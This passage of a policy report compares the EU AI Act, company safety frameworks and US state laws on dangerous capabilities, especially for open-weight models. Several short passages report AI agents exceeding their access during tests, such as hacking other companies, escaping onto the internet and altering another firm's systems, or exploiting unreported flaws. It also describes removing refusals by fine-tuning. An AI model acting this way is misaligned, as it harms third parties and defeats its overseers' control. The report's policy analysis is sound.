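2. It examines four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of people on a large scale.
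3. It tests the model with at least the skill that likely attackers would bring, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for improvements after the test and for safeguards that fail. If they are not acceptable, it does not release the model.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, usually by the day of release.
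6. It reports serious incidents within set times, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The fourth step is stricter than anything in the Act's lower tier, but the developer defines "acceptable" itself. The AI Office can review and challenge the developer's justification. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) still describes the Code as a powerful incentive for measurably safer practices. That seems fair, at least compared with the companies' own frameworks, which they could previously rewrite without justifying the changes to a regulator.

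The Code covers open-weight models but has no separate rules for them. It requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. One measure it suggests is withholding the weights at first. It is an open question whether any safeguard on published weights can meet this standard.

### Allowances for models already public

The Code makes two allowances based on comparison with existing models, both narrower than the competitor clauses in company frameworks. A developer need not protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, this allowance will exempt more older closed models from the security duties. The Code does not specify how to compare a closed model that is better at biology with an open-weight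 model that is better at hacking.

The other allowance is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer can then skip the independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the reports that the Code otherwise requires every six months. The developer must still assess the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

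The Code restricts which models can serve as the reference. The developer must have enough information about the model, which is easy for its own models but may be hard for a competitor's, even with the weights. The model must also have been on the market before the Code was published, or have passed the Code's full assessment. A competitor's new release that has not passed this assessment therefore cannot serve as the reference, even if it has been widely downloaded. This prevents much of the upward drift in accepted risk that a marginal-risk standard can permit. Some drift is still possible because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability, and a model that has passed a full assessment can serve as the reference for the next one.

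The requirements are looser for models from before July 2025, because they need not have been assessed under the Code. But these models will soon be too old to be of much use as references for a frontier model.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission alone enforces the model tiers, through the AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments put the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems.

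The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will use these powers. The Commission can require access to a closed model's weights and all the access that the developer's own employees have, or more if the evaluation needs it. It can also require the developer to stop logging what the testers do. In urgent cases, with a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a violation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This last power is useful for an open-weight model only if the Commission learns enough to act before the developer publishes the weights.

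The first cases involve closed models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had hacked other companies. On December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but the Code calls for developers to manage risks during development too.

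The Commission also needs staff to use its legal powers. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and the other experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but recruits leading specialists by hiring quickly and paying salaries that are unusually high for government.

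### Four hard cases

A distilled model can have the abilities of a much larger one with far less training compute. Under the guidelines, its developer excludes the compute that trained the larger model but counts the compute used to generate training examples with it, including discarded ones, unless those examples are publicly accessible.

In an invented example, a developer spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model on text written by a large one. The large model uses about 10¹² FLOP per token, or piece of a word, and writes 10 trillion tokens, most of which the developer discards. Generating the text therefore takes 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the small model's total to 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the developer posts all the text online, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls below the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴.

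The calculation is harder if the text came from a competitor's service, because the developer may not know how large the competitor's model is. Under the guidelines, the developer's estimate should still be accurate to within 30%. If the developer took the text secretly, an honest estimate would also reveal that it had done so.

The small model can still belong in the upper tier despite falling below the compute threshold, because the Act's underlying test is capability. But the duty to notify depends on compute, so the Commission might first learn of the model when it is released publicly. The Commission could then designate the model under Annex XIII. One of the criteria, the number of registered users, suits open weights poorly because people who download a model from a public site and run it privately don't register with the developer. A larger problem is that the duties following designation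 start when the Commission informs the developer, and the weights may have been public for months by then.

Suppose a small model trained on genetic sequences can propose changes that would make a virus spread more easily, but cannot hold a conversation, summarize a contract or write software. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks from the general-purpose category, even if they were trained with plenty of compute. Their examples include a chess model and a weather model, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

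The biology model would probably fall outside both model tiers, however dangerous it was, and the Commission could not designate it, because only general-purpose models can have systemic risk under the Act. It does not fit the high-risk uses either, and the Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model that can operate the biology model is covered, since the Code lists access to other AI models among the sources of risk that a developer must consider. But the Act does not cover an expert's direct use of the biology model, which leaves its clearest gap in one of the fields where the worst possible harm is greatest.

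Under the guidelines, a downstream company that modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold for a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties of that tier. For other models, its duties cover only the changes it made.

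Hardly anyone who modifies a model reaches this threshold. If a developer trained a model on 50 trillion tokens, a company would have to train it on roughly 17 trillion more to reach it. Someone who removes the model's refusals with a few dozen examples uses a negligible fraction of that. Four teams could also each add 25% of the original compute, one after another, and double the total without any of them having to notify the Commission.

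The test makes more sense as a way of dividing responsibility. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of small ones, such as removing a model's refusals, and must plan for them. This puts the burden on the only party the regulator can easily find and spares the thousands of companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. But a person who deliberately makes a model more dangerous usually has no duties as a provider.

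Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity, even if the download is free, and the provider is the uploader rather than the website.

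The developer can exclude the EU if it does so clearly and unequivocally. If a European company still builds the model into a product, it becomes the provider of both. This could be an unwelcome surprise for a small firm, which would have to document a model it did not train. The exclusion would not stop anyone in the EU from downloading the weights and running them privately.

If the developer neither complies nor excludes the EU, the Commission can fine it. The fine is easier to collect from a company with European customers than from a laboratory that has none and gives its model away. The Act requires such a laboratory to appoint an EU representative if its model has systemic risk, but a developer that ignores the rest of the Act would presumably ignore this duty too.

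### Compute as a sorting variable

Compute is especially useful as a trigger for rules on open-weight models because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and duties that must be met before publication need an early trigger. A capability test cannot trigger a duty until training is well under way, and its result depends on the testers' skill. Compute is also a single number, which a company can calculate from its hardware records or from the size of the model and its training data.

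Ng's horsepower objection still applies because compute does not measure danger. The European Commission accepts that the 10²⁵ threshold must change with the technology, and its guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. However, a developer can contest the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

The threshold covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should, and both errors get worse with time. As computing power gets cheaper, more models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without being near the frontier. According to CSET, GPT-4 is above the threshold, although it dates from 2023. The Code's lead drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties in the upper tier, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They called for a higher threshold, a fast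 way to contest it, and work on thresholds based on capability.

Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude models that are no longer advanced, but it would also exclude more of these efficient models, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

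In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵.

The Act's underlying test is also a problem because it is relative. The guidelines confirm that "the most advanced models" does not mean a fixed level of capability, so as closed models improve, a model must be able to do more to qualify. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so their developers may often be able to argue that the models do not qualify. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking, but could not break into the simulated network that two newer OpenAI models had breached.

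The Commission might well reject such an argument. It considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and it can designate a model for its impact as well as its abilities. But the existence of a better model behind a company's login page doesn't make a hospital with old software any safer from a downloaded one. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would still cover the downloaded model no matter how much the best models improved.

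## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and American law

AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks since 2023. California now requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws mostly let each company choose its own thresholds.

### How a capability threshold works

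A capability threshold connects a threat to a response that the company promises in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for hacking:

1. The threat scenario is that criminals, who are now limited by a shortage of skilled labor, use a model to carry out many more attacks.
2. The level of ability, called "High", begins when a model can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target, or can find and exploit important software flaws automatically.
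3. To test for that level, OpenAI runs automated tests with scores chosen in advance. It can then ask experts to look more closely.
4. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

People still have to interpret the tests. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

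The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That limits it to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Fraud and fake intimate images don't qualify. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025. It studies nuclear weapons but sets no threshold for them, partly because the necessary expertise is classified.

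OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company can allow for this with a safety margin, but the margin is hard to measure. Anthropic's first framework called for tests that would still hold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) admits that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

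METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company frameworks. Nine companies described conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI has a higher level, "Critical", for models that could create a new kind of threat. For hacking, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

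OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged about 76% in July. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Astra also did well on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

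OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release on September 3. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems monitor for misuse and can stop the model partway through a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

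The threshold therefore had an effect, though OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the framework as Astra approached Critical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but outsiders still could not know beforehand what Critical would require.

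Nearly all of Astra's protections depend on OpenAI hosting the model. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and a criminal with a private copy would avoid that expense.

### Four frameworks and published weights

The table gives the wording that METR collected for biology in December 2025. Since then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published new versions of their frameworks, and OpenAI has been working on one.

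| Company | Ability that triggers a response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lets a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | Technology available in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
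| Meta | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophe, for instance by letting a small, unskilled group do complex laboratory work | Everything else available |

The first three baselines stay fixed when somebody else publishes a dangerous model, but Meta's does not.

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit rules for open weights. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its tests should include fine-tuning. Publishing the weights of an existing model can also require a new review, even if the model has not changed. For a model at the High capability level, OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The last two arguments fail once the weights are public, because OpenAI can no longer monitor users or choose who has access. The first fails because users can cheaply fine-tune the model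 to give dangerous help. The framework does not forbid publishing a High model, but it is hard to see how one could meet the requirements. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because that model had stayed below High.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and its planned safeguards depend on the weights staying unpublished. In 2024, it described four layers of protection for more dangerous models, all run on computers it controls: access controls, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and a quick response when someone finds a way around the other layers.

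Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its leading Gemini models closed. Its framework calls for protecting a model's weights against theft when the model reaches certain capability thresholds. Publishing those weights would defeat the protection, so the thresholds in effect limit how capable Gemma can become.

Meta wrote its framework when publishing weights was central to its strategy. Under the 2025 version, Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the risk. A high-risk model would stay with a small research team, and a moderate-risk model could be released. This ties risk levels to release decisions more directly than the other frameworks do, but a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so its classification depends heavily on how Meta interprets "uniquely". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found 57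 new commitments in Meta's 2026 version, more than in any other revision it traced.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, loosened such unilateral commitments. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and a trust that helps govern the company can ask outsiders to review those reports. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

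The current policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. On November 30 it announced that it had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists voluntary steps by Anthropic and proposes principles for legislation. While it lasts, a voluntary pause protects the public just as well as a promised one, but nobody outside the company can object if it ends early.

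### What outsiders can check

SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

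The companies did worst on matters that nuclear engineers would consider basic. Most scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. SaferAI scored written commitments, so a careless company with a thorough document could outscore a careful one with a brief document. Its choice of criteria also involved judgment. But the law increasingly relies on these documents, and the low scores show that some of them contain little a regulator could enforce.

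Companies also change their frameworks without clearly telling readers what has changed. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments. The companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a threshold, to who must act or to how firmly the company is bound.

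For 64% of these changes (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), a reader of the company's account could not tell that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The account mentioned the general subject in some of these cases, but for 30% of all the changes it did not mention even that.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind originally defined a threshold for AI research partly as progress at double the 2020–2024 pace. When it replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

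Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every change for most revisions, but it did not do so for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its account of the changes in that version omitted 27 of the 86 material ones.

Zhu worked alone, using AI models to help classify the changes, and no one else independently checked the classifications. Other AI models often gave different answers from his on whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, but using their answers moved the main percentages by only a few points. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose, and the employees who wrote the accounts may just have described what they were proudest of.

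### SB 1047 and its shutdown duty

California's legislature tried to set legal limits on dangerous models in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million. It would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harms as:

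- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and completely. Defenders of open weights objected that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement would effectively ban publishing weights. Legislators responded by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls.

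A related objection still applied after the amendment. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified versions, unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning the model. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for planning against it, and some developers might have kept their models closed for fear of liability. That would have been a serious loss if the models were harmless, but discouraging the publication of models that could help cause mass casualties was much of the bill's purpose.

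The bill's $100 million cost threshold was another weakness. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review, points out that a model had to exceed both this and the compute threshold, while computing was getting cheaper. The note cites a projection that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the price fell by the same percentage each year, such a run would cost less than $100 million after about 16 months. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar figure, so the bill would have covered fewer and fewer of the models it was written for.

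Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it would not have covered smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. An early draft had covered any model expected to perform as well as those above the compute threshold, which would have included at least the efficient general models. Legislators removed that clause after pressure from industry.

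### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's next law, SB 53, replaced the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases with duties to publish and report. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds for its main duties.

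| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

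The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers. Illinois is the first state to require an audit of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a reader of its website cannot do.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of hacking or weapons ability. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without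 meaningful oversight, or from the model escaping control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so a company could meet its own standard while ignoring dangers that fall within the state's definition.

Developers can disregard information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A large developer therefore cannot point to an open-weight model that gives the same advice on weapons to argue that its own model's advice poses no catastrophic risk. This rule avoids some of the upward drift that competitor clauses in company frameworks allow.

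California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The European Union's 3% limit would allow a $15 million fine for the same company, and the gap grows with revenue.

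Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go further. If a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary document, California may have trouble fining it for failing to follow its framework, though the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

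SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Zhu argues that the company should also have to list each commitment that changed and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would add little work, since the company presumably has the old version, and it would help auditors notice when a company has lowered the standard they are checking it against.

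### Three developers under these laws

Suppose three developers publish the weights of equally capable models, each completing an average of 25 of the 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company. That average is invented, as are all the other figures. The EU row assumes that each developer offers its model in the EU.

| | American start-up | Large American developer | Chinese laboratory |
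|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training cost | $60 million | $300 million | $40 million |
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $20 billion | $800 million |
| SB 1047, if enacted | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Some duties | All duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act's main duties | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU systemic-risk tier | Presumed to be in it | Presumed to be in it | Presumed to be in it |

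Under SB 53, the start-up must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. It does not need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. If the start-up had downloaded another company's model and fine-tuned it, its position would be less clear. The law counts both the original training and later modifications toward the 10²⁶ threshold, but does not make clear whether a second company must include the compute the first one used.

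The large American developer has every duty under SB 53, but the law does not forbid it to publish the weights. If its framework promises to withhold models at this level, publishing would be a violation and could bring a fine. Otherwise, the company can publish after describing its risk assessment. A small laboratory owned by the same company would also count as large, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates.

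The state laws do not cover the Chinese laboratory because it used too little compute. If it trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would legally become a large frontier developer. California could enforce its law much more easily against a technology group with offices and customers in the United States than against a laboratory that had neither and posted its weights on a public site.

### The federal review

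The federal government has no law like these, but it reviews some models before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the result voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls or other intervention.

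Little is known about how the review works. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American companies' open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese models too. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information. Public knowledge of the exclusion therefore comes from press reports, and the administration could alter the policy without announcing the change.

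MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. They were responding to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models to punish alleged distillation of American ones. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the exclusion gave them more than they needed.

One argument for the exclusion is that reviewing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can ban customers who appear to be distilling it. The accidents he describes support a better argument. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the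 internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems, although nobody had removed its safeguards. Most businesses will run an open-weight model roughly as they received it, so its ordinary behavior matters even if criminals will use a different version.

Reviewers can also test what a model can do with its safeguards removed. The result is more useful for an open-weight model, because its developer can act on it only before publication. Under the exclusion, releases that nobody can reverse get the least scrutiny, and a company might avoid review by publishing a model's weights. In August, Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that model less rigorously than its closed predecessor.

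The capability lag is a stronger argument for the exclusion. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, the government will usually have already seen the same abilities in a closed model. It might then learn little from reviewing every open-weight release, and the reviews could delay small developers that cannot wait. However, reviewers may have accepted the closed model because of its monitoring and restricted access, which the open-weight model lacks. A single open-weight release could also close the gap.

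Supporters of the exclusion add that a review is of little use unless the government can block models that fail, and that a block would stop law-abiding Americans while criminals downloaded copies abroad. MacCarthy answers that American law can reach the websites and cloud companies that most people would use. Even without a power to block, a review could tell hospitals and software companies what to prepare for. He also argues that if the United States reviewed every model offered in its market, it could use access to that market to persuade China to cooperate on safety. That might work for a Chinese company with American customers, but a laboratory that gives its weights away would lose less by being shut out.

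On balance, the case for exempting the most capable open-weight models is weak. An exemption for models clearly less capable than those people can already download would be easier to defend and would spare most small developers.

### Company size, compute and measured capability

The three invented developers' models are equally good at hacking, but the state laws treat each developer differently. This is partly deliberate. Revenue is easy to check and a sensible measure of who can afford lawyers, auditors and a long safety framework. A revenue threshold also avoids one of SB 1047's mistakes, since AI companies' revenue has tended to rise while the cost of a given training run falls.

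Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, especially for open weights, because a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from most of the people who use it. A start-up could spend $1 billion of investors' money on training, publish the most capable model in the world, and still fall below California's revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's preferred trigger, spending on research and development, would include that start-up before it had any sales, but would still miss a small team that produced a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one.

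The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, so the Chinese laboratory falls under EU law but not SB 53. Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the laboratory but also many harmless models, so the duties at that level would have to be light.

Measured capability is the variable closest to the danger, but American legislators have mostly left it to companies, perhaps because tests are hard to write into a statute and soon become outdated. The cost of testing varies widely. A start-up could not be expected to run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, but at mid-2026 prices ten attempts at the simulated attack on a company network would cost less than $1,000, provided a government institute supplied the simulated network and the staff.

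A law could use each of the three variables for a different purpose. Compute or research spending would determine who must have a model tested before publishing its weights, the test results would determine which safety duties apply, and revenue would affect only the paperwork and the size of fines. American and British government tests of Kimi K3 showed that testing can be done in the days between a model's hosted launch and the planned publication of its weights.

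## Which duties still work once weights are public

A law can put an open-weight model in the right tier and still achieve little, because most of the usual duties of a high tier suit hosted services. The table shows how those duties apply to a model that anyone can download.

| Duty | Does it survive publication? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, but it is most useful beforehand | Outsiders can test their own copies, but the developer can no longer keep a dangerous model private |
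| Documentation | Yes | The developer can post it with the weights, though people who modify the model may not pass it on |
| Refusal training | Partly | Unmodified copies still refuse, but anyone can remove the refusals |
| Monitoring | Only on the developer's own service | Private copies send the developer no records |
| Incident reporting | Partly | The developer can report only what it hears about |
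| Correction | Partly | The developer can post a better version but cannot install it |
| Protection from theft | No | Nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download |
| Withdrawal | Barely | The official download disappears, but existing copies keep working |

Refusal training remains useful once weights are public because most users never try to remove it, even though doing so is easy. If a tutoring company runs a model as published, the model still declines to help a pupil build a weapon. But users can lose the refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model for a product should therefore test it again, and a regulator can enforce this duty because it can find the company.

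Developers can also publish a guard model, a second model that screens requests and answers. An attacker will leave it out, but a small business gets a filter it could not have built itself.

Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect sources of information for incident reporting. If criminals start asking a hosted model for help with a new kind of fraud, people with private copies of similar models are probably trying it too. Developers can also share warnings with each other and look for modified versions on public sites. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. These sources don't show what a careful attacker does on a private machine.

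Documentation duties work best once weights are public, but the documents can get separated from the model. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. Hosting sites could reduce this by requiring uploaders to name the original model and link to its safety documents.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

A safety test can change the decision to publish a model only if it is done before publication. It also has to cover more than the exact model the developer plans to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test applies to one particular set of weights. Other people can produce modified versions that would have failed the test, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

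Testers therefore need to modify the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. AISI recommends giving auditors full access to the weights, because a model's answers to questions cannot show what it would do after fine-tuning.

Suppose a model is subject to the invented law on hacking ability, which sets a threshold of 20 steps in a simulated break-in. The figures are also invented.

| Version tested | Steps completed |
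|---|---|
| As published, with refusals | 4 |
| With refusals removed | 17 |
| Fine-tuned for hacking and given better tools | 22 |

Only the last version crosses the threshold, but a capable attacker would use that version. The first result is still useful to a business that plans to run the model unmodified. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies publish results both with and without safeguards, and cautions that even tests without them only approximate the worst case. The difference between the two results also tends to grow with model size, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite, so the largest models tend to lose the most protection when their safeguards are removed.

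How hard testers should try depends on whom they are worried about. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of the model's developer. Testing only for ordinary users would be a mistake, because ordinary users can download what a professional team has made.

Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer that got a worrying result could decide afterward that no real attacker would have had so much money or time.

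Tse and colleagues also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify open-weight models and nobody monitors their use. The lack of monitoring is a sound reason. But if testers have already measured the worst-case modified model, their result partly accounts for the risk from modification, and a regulator that also lowered the threshold for that risk would be counting it twice. It would be clearer to measure the worst case and then lower the threshold only as much as the lack of monitoring requires.

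Few developers test in this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND in May, sets out four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. It covers 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four criteria, and most met none.

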